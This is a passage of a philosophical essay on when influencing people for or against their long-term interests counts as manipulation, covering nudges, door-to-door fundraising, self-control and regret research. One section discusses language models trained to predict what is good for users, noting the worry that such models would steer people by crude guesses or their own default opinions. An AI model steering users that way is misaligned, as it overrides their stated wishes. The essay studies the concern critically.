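The interests claim might account for this by counting respectful treatment among a person's interests. Sunstein (2016), in *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, allows that dignity may be either a part of welfare or a separate value. If it is a part, then a friend who bribes the woman against her wishes slightly damages her interests. But the interests claim was supposed to be a way of judging influence by what it promotes. On this reading, we would have to decide whether the friend's method was disrespectful before we could say whether he had served her interests.

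### Motives that the target doesn't recognise

The woman knows that she likes milkshakes, so she can take this into account. Eric Cave distinguishes such conscious "concerns" from motives people don't know they have, and calls engaging the unconscious ones "motive manipulation". In one of his examples, someone who has grudgingly agreed to see a play makes sure to miss the opening by exploiting a companion's unconscious compulsion to go back and check the stove.

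Suppose the friend has noticed that the woman can't bear her sister to do better than her, though she has never admitted this to herself. He remarks that her sister has joined a running club. She gets up at once and says she feels like going. She may get just as fit as she would have if a milkshake had motivated her, but because she didn't recognise the rivalry, she couldn't consider whether to be moved by it, and she might have been ashamed of it if she had. She also couldn't have consented to this in advance without learning about the motive, which would then no longer have been hidden from her.

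We can't condemn every influence that works through motives people haven't noticed, because a warm voice or a tidy room probably works that way. It seems worse when the target would disown the motive, or when the influencer relies on the target not noticing it.

The four explanations give different results for the four versions of the milkshake:

| | Harm | Autonomy | Respect | Outsiders know less |
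|---|---|---|---|---|
| She asked for the push | No objection | No objection | No objection | No objection, since she told him what she wants |
| She would have agreed | No objection | Little objection if he is open about it | He should ask if he can | Depends on how well he knows her |
| She has refused | No objection | Objection | Objection | He ignores the best evidence he has |
| She is never told | Objection only if her false beliefs cost her something | Objection | Objection | She can't correct his mistakes |

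### Is manipulation wrong in itself?

The woman's craving and the effect on her reasoning about Tuesday evening are the same in all of these versions, yet the friend wrongs her in only some of them. This is a problem for anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong because of what it does to the target's reasoning.

Sophie Gibert argues against what she calls the Reasoning View in *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 2023). In its standard form, this view holds that wrongful manipulation is wrong because it impairs the target's practical reasoning, bypasses it or influences it non-rationally. She instead defends the Reductive View, that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right the target has against interference.

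In *Manipulation in Work and Play*, an unpublished reply, Parmer (2024) describes several of Gibert's counterexamples. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the sweaters will seem cheap afterwards and he will pay more for them. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe, to provoke him into taking bad shots. A police negotiator gets a hostage-taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. All three make someone reason worse, but Gibert thinks none of them does anything wrong, even pro tanto. She points out that nobody owes the hostage-taker an apology.

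Parmer isn't persuaded, because nobody owes the hostage-taker an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is still the kind of act that needs a justification. He adds that people disagree about whether tactics like the saleswoman's are acceptable. Where they are acceptable, as perhaps in basketball, the players may be following a convention that allows what would otherwise be wrong.

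Parmer also argues that Gibert has to find a violated right in every wrongful case. In one of Gibert's examples, Molly and Sue both like Tom. Molly tells Tom, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will give up on Sue. Gibert says Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Since Gibert has no general theory of which rights we have, Parmer finds it arbitrary for her to accept that right but reject a right not to be manipulated.

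This is a fair criticism, but Gibert's view still explains the milkshake cases rather well. The woman gives up any complaint by asking for the bribe and gains one by forbidding it, which is how rights usually work. The view explains the secret voucher less well, unless she has a right to know who is trying to influence her. It isn't clear that friends have such a right when someone is planning a surprise.

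Shlomo Cohen goes further in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2026), arguing that manipulation isn't pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also denies that it is bad without being wrong, because it is so important to a good human life as a "social lubricant". It helps people cooperate and get past their inhibitions where rational argument would be useless or make things worse. His examples include calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that the two of you can talk more easily. In his 2025 book, he argued that manipulation isn't even typically bad, and seems so only because the most extreme cases are.

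In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle accepts that the concept of manipulation is vague enough for Cohen to define it broadly, and thinks that a neutral definition may suit scientists who study how organisms influence each other. But people who accuse someone of manipulation normally mean it as a criticism, and a neutral definition leaves that out. Even with a neutral definition, Cohen still has to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong.

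Noggle and Cohen disagree partly about which acts to call manipulation. Noggle could agree that putting a nervous guest at ease is good but deny that it is manipulation, because the guest makes no mistake. They differ more deeply over acts that do induce mistakes. Noggle thinks that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad, so the friend who invents a companion at the gym has done something bad to the woman, even though it saves her from the larger mistake of staying at home. Cohen questions whether mistakes are bad in the same way as manipulation. People who discover that someone has manipulated them often feel violated, but few feel violated by an ordinary mistake.

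Marcia Baron takes a position between them that seems to fit the cases better than either extreme. She thinks there is a presumption that manipulation is wrong, but that it doesn't apply in some cases, such as a feint in sport or a sad scene in a play. Where it does apply, the wrong is only pro tanto, so a serious enough danger can outweigh it. Irving's tactic would be a case where the presumption applies. It doesn't apply to the bribe the woman asked for, if that is manipulation at all.

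### Nudges

Much of the debate about paternalistic influence concerns nudges. A surgeon who thinks a patient should have an operation can say that 90 percent of patients survive it, or that 10 percent die. The two statements are equivalent, but some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to the operation if they hear the first. Is it acceptable for the surgeon to choose the first for that reason?

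Richard Thaler and Sunstein, who introduced the idea of nudging, meant nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard is stricter than the interests claim because it excludes benefits the target wouldn't recognise. By this standard, placing fruit at eye level would be acceptable for a diner who is trying to eat better, but not for one who has thought about it and prefers cake.

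In a cafeteria, both diners walk past the same shelf. The standard also doesn't specify when people should judge, and a diner may want fruit at breakfast, cake at the counter and fruit again by mid-afternoon. Sunstein has argued that a nudge meets the standard if it helps people overcome a self-control problem they know they have. The economist Robert Sugden has questioned whether people who admit to bad habits really want others to steer them away from those habits. Some clearly do, such as the social media users who set limits on their own apps, but others in the same experiment didn't want to change.

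Defenders of nudges often argue that nobody can avoid framing a choice. A surgeon has to give one figure first, and a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. Sunstein (2025), in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1*, therefore thinks it pointless to object to nudging in general, though people can reasonably object to particular nudges. Sunstein adds that concern for either welfare or autonomy will often require nudging. Nudging can serve autonomy because sensible defaults for printers and pensions leave people more time for decisions they care about.

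The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the argument from unavoidability with an example. Jones is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview and can't help bumping into other passengers. One of them is a rival for the job, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, to make him late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse this bump. Likewise, the fact that people will always be subject to some non-rational influence doesn't justify using it on purpose.

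The story counts against the claim that a nudge is justified just because nudging is unavoidable. But it doesn't show that nudges are wrong, because Jones harms his rival to help himself. Suppose he had instead nudged a dozing stranger towards the door at the stop where she had asked him to wake her. That would also be deliberate, but she would probably thank him. We still have to ask what the person wanted and whether she had agreed to it, and the crowding makes little difference to the answer.

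Sunstein's *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* (2025) argues that a convincing objection is less likely when a nudge has a legitimate aim and is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny. The surgeon could give both figures and explain why she recommends the operation. Public scrutiny lets people complain and vote, but it doesn't mean they have consented. A patient who reads on a poster that surgeons prefer to quote survival rates hasn't agreed to let her own surgeon do so.

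Surveys suggest that most people don't object to nudges as such. In a nationally representative American survey that Sunstein published in 2016, 87 percent supported calorie labels in chain restaurants, 74 percent supported graphic warnings on cigarettes, and 56 percent supported requiring large grocery stores to display healthy food prominently. Only about a quarter accepted a default that would give $50 of taxpayers' money to the Red Cross unless they opted out. Support fell when people distrusted the motives behind a nudge, or thought that inattentive people would end up with something they didn't want.

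People also tended to slightly prefer nudges that inform them over nudges that work without their noticing, but they were more tolerant of unnoticed nudges when the aim was to help with self-control. When Sunstein and Lucia Reisch asked people in six European countries about subliminal messages in cinemas to discourage smoking and overeating, support ranged from about a quarter in Denmark to just over half in Italy.

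These answers are evidence against the idea that people regard all hidden influence as an insult. But respondents were judging policies for everybody, and many of those who approve of frightening pictures on cigarette packets don't smoke. A majority can't consent on behalf of a smoker who would rather not see the pictures.

### Language models that predict what is good for people

A friend can usually help only if he happens to know what the target wants. Some researchers have considered training language models to work out what each user wants. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, suggests asking users to judge a model's advice after a delay, when they have seen its consequences. A model might recommend one of three articles, and the user would judge the recommendation only after reading all three. The same method could be used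 for advice about a hobby or a college course.

Jones and Bergen fear that this kind of training could lead to a more insidious form of manipulation. Predicting what will be good for someone is difficult, and there may be little data. The model would then steer people by a crude approximation of what they would want on reflection, undermining the autonomy that the training was meant to protect. Sunstein's argument about outsiders applies here too, since the model knows the user only through text.

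*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) gives the worry some support. It compared two ways of using language models to predict how people would vote on policies. As "delegates", the models reproduced people's own preferences, and as "trustees" they also gave weight to people's long-term interests. The trustees' decisions were closer to expert consensus on well-understood issues, but more biased towards the models' own default opinions on issues without clear agreement. If personal advice works the same way, a model could safely encourage someone to stop smoking, but its view of whether changing careers would serve her long-term interests might mostly reflect its own leanings.

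Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose something closer to the woman's request on Sunday. They want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. They imagine a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. One comforting reply does no harm, but after weeks of them she may have put off facing the truth. In the proposed mode, a model could challenge her, but it would have to explain why by citing her stated goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it or switch the mode off.

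This is a good answer to most of the objections, largely because the model would give reasons and wouldn't need to exploit an impulse. Anderson and colleagues admit that it doesn't remove all paternalism, since companies can still steer users through defaults, labels and screen design. A user who chooses a "coach" mode also hasn't agreed to every method a coach might use, just as the woman's request for a bribe didn't cover a lie.

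Some people will never choose such a mode. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to help people flourish, asks what a system should do when its view of someone's long-term good conflicts sharply with what that person says they want. It also asks whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions have the standing to define flourishing. The friend at the gym could settle that by asking one person, but a company that trains a single model for millions of users has to build in some answer before any of them use it.

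## Is it wrong to influence people against their own long-term interests?

The milkshake cases were about whether benefiting the target is enough to make influence ethical. The other half of the interests claim is that influence is unethical when it undermines the target's long-term interests. This looks wrong when other people are affected, because it is often right to ask someone to do something that will leave them worse off.

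Suppose a man burns down his own warehouse for the insurance money, and a court jails one of his former employees for it. Nobody suspects the owner until his sister finds out and persuades him to confess. She tells him he'll probably lose his business and spend years in prison, and she asks him to imagine being the jailed employee. Suppose also that confessing brings him no relief, and that keeping quiet wouldn't have troubled him. The interests claim implies that his sister acted unethically, though most people would admire her.

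The sister relies on feeling as well as argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that appeals to the Golden Rule often do the same, and that it is hard to believe they are all manipulative. It also suggests that making someone feel guilty may not be manipulation if they prefer to do something seriously immoral. The owner ought to feel guilty, so his sister is helping him see his situation as it is.

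People also talk each other into sacrifices that nobody has a duty to make. A man with kidney failure asks his cousin to donate a kidney, and explains the operation, the weeks off work and the small lasting risk to her health. A lifeboat captain urges a young fisherman to join the volunteer crew, after telling him about the two men it has lost. The cousin and the fisherman would both be safer refusing. If they agree, it's hard to see how anyone has wronged them, even if the fisherman later drowns.

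The interests claim also fails in the opposite direction, by implying that some unethical influence is ethical. An accountant shows a roofer how to bill elderly customers for repairs they don't need. He is honest with the roofer, and his advice works well. The sums are too small for anyone to investigate, and the roofer retires early on the proceeds. The accountant has promoted the roofer's long-term interests, so the interests claim implies that he acted ethically. One could reply that the fraud is against the roofer's interests, because it is risky or will corrupt him. But then the accountant's fault would be that he gave the roofer bad advice, when the people he wronged are the customers.

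The interests claim considers only the target's good, so it can describe, at most, what an influencer owes the target, not whether the influence is ethical overall. Even as an account of what the target is owed, it seems too strict, because the warehouse owner has no complaint against his sister. She owed him honesty about the consequences of confessing, and perhaps some help in facing them, such as finding him a good lawyer before he went to the police.

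The lawyer is in a different position. If she pressed him to confess for the employee's sake, he could fairly say she had changed sides. Lawyers, doctors and pension advisers have agreed to look after someone's interests, so the interests claim describes their duties much better than those of a sister or a friend.

The interests claim can also lead to an acceptable answer for a bad reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines an FBI interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. If revealing it earns her a shorter prison sentence, the interests claim supports the interrogator, but only because she benefits, not because the people living near the bomb are protected.

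### Barnhill's self-interest clause

Anne Barnhill also connects manipulation with self-interest, but she makes it part of her 2014 definition. She keeps Noggle's idea that manipulators make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal. She adds that the person influenced must fall short in a way that is "typically not in her self-interest", or that is probably not in her interest on this occasion.

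One of Barnhill's own examples, which James Dunstan discusses in his thesis, *Manipulation and Influence* (2023), shows why she wants this clause. A president who went to Yale feels intense competitive malice towards Princeton graduates. His adviser thinks re-election would be good for him but worries that he isn't trying hard enough, so she reminds him that his opponent went to Princeton. Such malice is hardly an ideal emotion, and without the clause we would probably have to say that the adviser manipulates him. Barnhill thinks this isn't manipulation, and with the clause she can say that the malice serves his interests.

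In a 2015 review of the book containing Barnhill's chapter, Gerald Harrison explains that she distinguishes malice a person can't fully control, which is typically bad for them, from the cold, well-controlled kind. Playing on the uncontrolled kind is manipulative. So whether the adviser manipulates the president seems to depend partly on how well the president controls his malice.

The clause is about the failing, not the action it leads to. Barnhill describes a nurse who gets a patient to take his medicine by flirting with him. The medicine is good for him, but, as Harrison puts it, it isn't in his interests to be someone who needs flirting before he'll take it. Barnhill can therefore call the nurse a manipulator even though the patient benefits. Under the interests claim, by contrast, only what the influencer promotes matters, so the nurse's conduct would be acceptable.

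Some readers take the clause to be stricter than this. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, says Barnhill requires manipulation to hurt the target's self-interest. Dunstan also reads it strictly, and objects with a second version of the story, in which the opponent never went to Princeton and the adviser lies about it. Believing the lie is still in the president's interests, but the adviser has clearly manipulated him. This is a good objection to the strict reading, but Barnhill's actual wording may avoid it, since false beliefs about opponents are typically bad for a politician, even if this one happens to help.

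Her definition also deals well with the sacrifices described above. The warehouse owner's guilt is fitting, so he doesn't fall short of any ideal, and his sister isn't manipulating him. But suppose the man with kidney failure tells his cousin that nobody else in the family is a match, when his brother is. He has given her a false belief about something important, which is typically bad for anyone, so he has manipulated her.

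The clause is more of a problem when the failing does the target no harm. A fundraiser flatters a lonely retired man until he thinks he is the most public-spirited person in the village, and he pays for a new roof on the village hall. He can easily afford it, people start inviting him to things, and he is happier than he has been for years. His inflated opinion of himself isn't against his interests here. Whether such opinions typically are is a question for psychologists, some of whom have argued that slightly flattering beliefs about oneself are healthy. It would be strange to have to wait for their results before deciding whether the fundraiser manipulated him.

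Cohen counts charity letters that use pictures and stories to stir up pity or alarm as everyday manipulation. Not everyone would agree. But if such a letter does manipulate a well-off reader into sending $20 she'll never miss, exaggeration or distortion must be what makes it manipulative, since she has lost almost nothing.

One could drop the clause and return to Noggle's definition, but then the president's adviser may count as a manipulator, though a fairly harmless one. Dunstan thinks we can avoid even this, because the adviser may believe that such a rivalry is appropriate for a man like the president. If she thinks it is childish and uses it anyway, it seems fairly reasonable to call her manipulative.

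### Giving that people would pay to avoid

Giving to charity leaves people with less money, but many are glad they gave. Others give because they find it awkward to refuse. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) distinguished these motives in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*. Between April and October 2008, they sent fundraisers, mostly students, to 7,668 households in wealthy towns around Chicago. Some collected for a well-liked local children's hospital and others for a hurricane research centre in North Carolina that few residents knew.

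The households fell into three groups. One got no warning. Another found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, stating the hour when someone would visit. The third got the same flyer with a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed. A warning should make people more likely to be at home and to give if they mostly enjoy giving, and less likely if they mostly give under pressure.

Without a flyer, about 41 percent of households answered the door. The plain flyer reduced this share by 9 percent, and the flyer with the box by 23 percent. The plain flyer did not change how many people gave, perhaps because it brought some willing givers to the door while others hid. With the box, the share of households giving fell by 28 percent for the hospital and 40 percent for the research centre. Almost all the fall was in gifts of $10 or less.

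The results on giving are less secure than those on answering the door. In the raw figures, more households gave to the hospital when the flyer had the box than when there was no flyer (7.9 percent against 6.8 percent). The fall appears only after adjusting for which fundraiser called and when. This adjustment matters because the researchers didn't run every version throughout the study. The adjusted fall is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only when the two charities are combined.

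DellaVigna and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and to a separate experiment in which they paid people to answer surveys. They estimated that refusing the hospital in person felt as bad as losing $3.75, and refusing the research centre felt as bad as losing $1.44. About three-quarters of the hospital's donors would have given something without any pressure, but some gave more than they wanted to, and only about half of donors were glad of the visit. On average, a visit left people worse off by the equivalent of $1.10 for the hospital and $0.44 for the research centre, including households where nobody answered.

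After paying the fundraisers, the hospital gained only about $0.24 per household, and the research centre lost money. In the model, offering the opt-out box roughly halves the harm to the people approached and slightly increases what the hospital keeps, because fundraisers can skip the houses that have opted out. That increase is well within the margin of error, but nothing suggests that the hospital would lose money by letting people avoid the visit.

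People may have hidden for another reason: they might dislike talking to strangers but be happy to help the hospital. If so, we would expect some of them to send a cheque, yet only one of the 7,668 households gave by mail or online. DellaVigna and colleagues also consider that people may dislike the idea of giving when they read the flyer but enjoy it when the fundraiser is in front of them. Their estimates would then reflect people's preferences when reading the flyer rather than when giving. This would reverse the usual account of self-control, because the cooler, earlier judgement would be the less generous one.

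If we take the estimates at face value, some people give because they want to and others because of social pressure, and under the interests claim we can't easily tell them apart by what they gave up. In the model, social pressure disappears once someone gives $10, so a person who gives $50 does it because she wants to. Her neighbour, who gives $5 and wishes he had been out, has more reason to complain even though she made the larger sacrifice.

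He may not have much of a complaint against the student, who only knocked and asked. He would have a stronger one if she had noticed his discomfort and stood in silence until he found his wallet. Then she would be relying on his wish to end an awkward moment, as a teenager does when nagging for a phone.

Someone's wish to avoid being asked doesn't settle whether asking them is wrong either. The warehouse owner would have paid a good deal to avoid his sister's visits, but she was right to keep coming because her demand was fair. The neighbour with $5 was mainly avoiding embarrassment, and if he had thought he owed the hospital something, he could have posted the money.

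### Three ways to repair the claim

The most modest repair is to apply the interests claim only to self-regarding choices, meaning those that mainly affect the person who makes them. The claim would still cover the gym and the pension but not the confession or the fraud. But Frank's drinking would also affect his family, and a larger pension contribution may leave less for the client's children, so many cases would be hard to classify. The restricted claim also leaves out the cousin, because her choice affects someone else. Yet she could die on the operating table because of a lie, and a theory of ethical influence ought to cover that case.

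Another way to repair the view is to count people's moral aims among their long-term goals, and judge influence by whether it serves those goals. If the warehouse owner has always wanted to be a decent man, his sister is helping him to be one. This also fits the case of the woman who gave $50. But the owner may not care about being decent. His callousness would then make it wrong for his sister to persuade him, which can't be right. The terrorist may have worked for years towards the explosion, so it may be one of her long-term goals. And the roofer may have no moral aims that the accountant's advice would frustrate.

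One could answer that being just is in everyone's interests, whether they care about it or not. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that a wrongdoer is better off being punished, and that the best use of rhetoric would be to accuse oneself and one's family. On this view, the sister does her brother a favour and the accountant harms the roofer. However, we would have to know which choice was just before we could say which was in the target's interests, so appealing to those interests would no longer help us decide. It is also hard to believe that the fisherman's life went better for him because he drowned at 23.

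The last repair adds the condition that the influence must not wrongfully harm other people. This resolves the accountant's case, but the sister still fails the test because her brother still loses by confessing. To approve of her, we would have to let the employee's benefit outweigh the owner's loss. But if we simply add up everyone's gains and losses, we may also have to approve of the lie about the kidney, since the sick man probably gains more than his cousin loses.

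| | Original claim | Self-regarding choices only | Moral aims count as goals | No wrongful harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sister persuades her brother to confess | Unethical | No answer | Ethical only if he cares about being decent | Unethical |
| The man asks his cousin honestly for a kidney | Unethical | No answer | Ethical if she wants to help him | Unethical |
| He lies to her to get it | Unethical | No answer | Ethical if she wants to help him | Unethical |
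| The accountant helps with the fraud | Ethical | No answer | Ethical unless the roofer cares about honesty | Unethical |

None of the columns separates the honest request for a kidney from the lie. The cousin gives up the same thing in both cases, perhaps from the same wish to help, so her interests and goals alone can't distinguish them. When he asks honestly, she can decide whether to make the sacrifice, knowing that his brother could make it instead. A better principle would let people ask for large sacrifices but require them to ask honestly, with rare exceptions for emergencies such as the bomb. That principle would have to include the influencer's method, which the interests claim leaves out.

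## Should long-term goals outrank short-term desires?

Frank's desire for a drink is as much his own as his desire to stay sober, yet the route claim and the interests claim both assume that long-term goals have more authority. This is easier to believe about Frank than about someone who has worked for ten years towards a career she never liked.

### Grounds for siding with the long term

In *Freedom of the will and the concept of a person*, Frankfurt (1971) notes that people have desires about their own desires. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants the craving not to move him. When he takes the drug anyway, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which wins. If Frank is like the unwilling addict, his co-worker is strengthening a desire that Frank has disowned.

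This is a good reason to side with Frank's sobriety, but it has nothing to do with time. A woman who answers work emails through dinner may wish that her children's jokes moved her more and her next promotion moved her less, so her higher-order desire supports the short-term side. Gary Watson also asked why higher-order desires should have any special authority, since they are only more desires, and a person might not care which of them wins.

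Another reason to favor long-term goals is that they are more stable. Frank has wanted to be sober for months, while his craving may pass in an hour. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) mention two rules of this kind in *Exerting Self-Control ≠ Sacrificing Pleasure*. Robert Nozick thought a person's true preference is the one they hold most of the time, and Jon Elster thought the true self is the one that can act strategically against the other, for instance by restricting its choices in advance.

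Neither rule always favors long-term goals, because a person can have a short-term desire more of the time and can also pursue it strategically. A heavy smoker may want a cigarette for most of his waking hours and want to give up only on Sunday mornings. A man who half intends to go home early can arrange to meet his friends at a bar so that leaving would be rude.

Economists often answer this question by judging welfare as if β were 1, with no extra weight on the present, because present bias affects only the moment of choice. The man in the first worked example opposed his late night out the day before and favored it only on the night itself. If we treat him as a separate self on each day, the selves who oppose the night out outnumber the one who favors it.

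But a short-term desire can be right even when it conflicts with what a person wants at most other times. The economist Douglas Bernheim has pointed out that people may think too abstractly when they plan ahead, and appreciate an experience properly only when it is in front of them. If so, planning ahead distorts their judgment of what the experience is worth.

We could avoid choosing between the selves by calling one option better than another only if none of them disagrees. This rule doesn't settle the case of the night out, because the man's selves disagree about it. But it works for the cinema-goer who foresaw her own impatience and used her ticket on the worst of four films. Even on the first Saturday, she would have preferred the last film to the one she saw, and on every later Saturday she would rather still have had the ticket. All her selves agree that she would have done better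 to wait. So we can sometimes say that a person has chosen badly without giving the long-term view special status, but most cases of temptation are more like the night out.

### Plans that don't deserve to win

People can show great self-control in carrying out a bad plan. Koi (2026), in *Value-deflationist self-control*, discusses Alfred Mele's example of Bruce, a boy who gives in to his friends and joins them in breaking into a house. He thinks he shouldn't be there and is so frightened that he needs self-control not to run away. Koi adds the example of Jenny, an injured professional athlete who has decided it would be best to retire but makes herself keep training, dieting and sleeping on a schedule.

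Most philosophers define self-control as acting on the more valuable of two motives. Koi defines it as keeping one's behavior in line with an intention despite a competing motive, whether or not the intention is good. On this definition, the effort someone puts into keeping a plan doesn't show that the plan matters more to them than the competing desire. Suppose Bruce is carrying out a plan against his better judgement, and a friend whispers, "Aren't you scared? Let's go home." She is appealing to an immediate fear, but she is urging him to do what he himself thinks is better.

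Mele would say that Bruce may also value courage or finishing what he started, so in a sense his self-control does serve something he ranks highly. Koi replies that with enough imagination one can redescribe any case, including the standard ones. Perhaps the dieter who refuses a slice of cake really values the cake more, and the diet is the temptation because it comes from social pressure to be thin. An onlooker can't tell from her refusal which description is true.

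People sometimes have no ranking of their desires and goals. In Koi's example, Joanna is furious that her husband has invited his racist cousin for the holidays. She stops herself from yelling at him, without knowing whether holding back is better than yelling. Koi thinks such cases are common, partly because conditions such as depression and ADHD can make it hard to rank options, as well as to stick to a ranking. Joanna doesn't yet have a considered view that someone trying to influence her could support.

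A person's considered view can also be worse than the feeling that opposes it. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes, as everyone has taught him, that helping Jim is stealing, so he sets off to report him. Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. Huck loses his resolve, lies to two men hunting for runaways, and despises himself for being weak.

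Philosophers have used Huckleberry Finn to argue that acting against one's own judgement can be better than following it. Nomy Arpaly argued in 2000 that it can also be more rational. When people judge what is best, they may overlook much of what they know and care about, while their feelings respond to it. In her example, Emily believes she should finish a doctorate in chemistry, but she becomes restless and unhappy. The causes of her unhappiness are good reasons to leave, given everything else she believes and wants. If she walks out one day while still thinking she ought to stay, she may be acting more rationally than if she had followed her judgement.

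Twain doesn't say whether Jim suspects what Huck is about to do. If Jim does, and praises Huck to stop him, he is using a sudden feeling to defeat a settled conviction, which is manipulation under the route claim. One could reply that Huck's affection for Jim is also lasting, even though he feels it sharply at that moment. That seems true, but then we can't identify the long-term side by asking Huck what he thinks he ought to do.

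Arpaly's argument doesn't support every tempter. Emily's restlessness is a response to things that matter to her, such as how she spends her days, but Frank's craving would be just as strong if drinking were about to cost him everything he cares about.

### Regretting too much restraint

In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Kivetz and Keinan (2006) argue that people often aren't satisfied when they look back on temptations they resisted, as we would expect them to be if long-term goals deserve priority. They use "hyperopia", the medical term for long-sightedness, to mean excessive concern with the future. They think guilt about indulging fades, while the feeling of having missed out lasts or even grows.

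In one of Keinan and Kivetz's studies, described in detail in their working version of the article, 31 airport travellers and 32 visitors to a city park recalled a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure, either in the past week or at least five years earlier. The researchers told half of them to recall choosing work and the others to recall choosing pleasure. Everyone then rated how much they now regretted the choice, from 1 (no regret at all) to 7 (a lot of regret).

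| | Choice made last week | Choice made at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Chose work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Chose pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

In another study, 69 students thought about either the winter break that had ended the week before or the previous year's. Those thinking about the recent break mostly wished they had worked, studied or saved more, while those thinking about the earlier one mostly wished they had travelled, spent or enjoyed themselves more. Twenty-four alumni at a reunion, thinking back 40 years, felt this second kind of regret even more strongly.

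These studies compared different people remembering different events. After five years, people probably recall unusual choices, such as missing a friend's wedding for a deadline, and few remember an ordinary evening of work long enough to regret it. Average regret was also below the middle of the scale in every group. The alumni had graduated from a well-known university decades before, which may have made it easier for them to wish they had studied less.

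Keinan and Kivetz (2008), in *Remedying Hyperopia*, found that thinking about distant regret can change what people choose. They offered 122 students a choice between two lottery prizes, a $30 drugstore voucher and a year's subscription to a guide to the city's nightlife. Of the students who first predicted which choice they would regret more in ten years, 68 percent chose the guide, compared with 34 percent of those who predicted their regret for the next day and 40 percent of those who made no prediction.

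Only one study, a diploma thesis at the University of Vienna, seems to have directly tried to repeat this experiment. In *Let Your Older Self Decide*, Kastner (2014) offered Austrian participants a concert voucher or a drugstore voucher. Those who thought ten years ahead chose the concert voucher significantly more often than those who made no prediction, but not significantly more often than those who thought one day ahead. This is weak support for the original result. Kastner excluded 64 of the 145 people recruited online, some of them for seeming unmotivated, and discarded a second sample. Only 40 people remained in the two groups that matter most, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

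A rival explanation draws on a pattern that Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec proposed in the 1990s, in which people at first regret what they did and later regret what they failed to do, whether or not pleasure is involved. FORRT's *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* lists one replication, in which three of the original studies held up with weaker effects and another did not. Keinan and Kivetz reply that this pattern can't explain their data, because choosing work and choosing pleasure were both things people did, yet regret about choosing work rose with time while regret about choosing pleasure fell.

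Even if the pattern is real, what the regret feels like matters. Daniel Kahneman thought that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and not very troubling. He tested this with his opponents, Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, in *Varieties of regret*, and they found that such regrets could involve either wistfulness or despair. A man who feels wistful about a trip he never took may still think he was right to stay and finish his degree.

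Kivetz and Keinan also limit their claim to dilemmas in which the best choice isn't obvious. They don't suggest, for example, that alcoholics will wish they had drunk more. But their studies are evidence against a general rule that people will later endorse the prudent option.

### Does each moment have a claim of its own?

Derek Parfit doubted that people are unified enough over time for the question of whether short-term desires or long-term goals represent the person to matter as much as it seems to. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that people are connected to their future selves by memory, character, intentions and so on, and that these links can be strong or weak. A person of twenty may have only weak links to the person she will be at seventy, and Parfit thought it could be reasonable for her to care less about that person. He also asked why people must give their future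 aims the same weight as their present ones if they needn't give other people's aims the same weight as their own.

Tempting people can still be harmful. Parfit thought we should regard great imprudence as morally wrong, much as if it harmed someone else. A boy who starts smoking may impose a painful death on his older self, who is only loosely connected to him. If someone talks the boy into his first cigarette, his older self can complain of it even if the boy can't.

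Parfit also described a case where the younger self seems to deserve more loyalty. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit a large estate in a few years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will become more selfish with age, so he signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse even if he begs her. By middle age, he wants to keep the estate. Even if he holds that wish calmly and for the rest of his life, it isn't clear that his wife should give in.

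Sebo's *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* applies a similar idea to a single day. Someone may have a "work self" that cares slightly more about work and a "family self" that cares slightly more about home. At breakfast the family self wants to leave for work at ten, but the person as a whole thinks it best to leave at nine. Sebo regards this overall view as a kind of average that the parts use to cooperate, as a family settles on a plan all its members can accept. If the family self cares more about staying at home that morning than about cooperating, it can be rational for the person to leave at ten.

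The drinking self may still be selfish. Sebo thinks that if it always ignores the person's other selves, it deserves their criticism, and that they may restrain it, for example by asking a friend to take away the car keys. But a part of a person, like a good member of a family, doesn't have to give way every time.

This is a better way to think about many small temptations than asking which desire is the real one. A friend who persuades an overworked lawyer to take Friday afternoon off is siding with a part of her that rarely gets its turn. Frank's co-worker can't say the same, because giving Frank's craving one turn might undo months of work by the rest of him. The comparison with a family is weak in one respect, though. When one family member stays in bed, another may have to do the chores, but the man who leaves at ten has to explain himself to his own boss. Describing him as several selves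 can therefore make an ordinary bad decision seem like a fair way to divide his day.

### The student's summer

Long-term goals and long-term interests are hard to separate in Frank's case, because sobriety is both. They differ for a twenty-year-old student who plans to be a surgeon. Her father has wanted this since she was small, and she now sincerely wants it more than anything else. She has a summer placement in a hospital laboratory. On the hottest day of her exams, a friend describes the swimming and long evenings at a lakeside cottage, and the student gives up the placement to go there.

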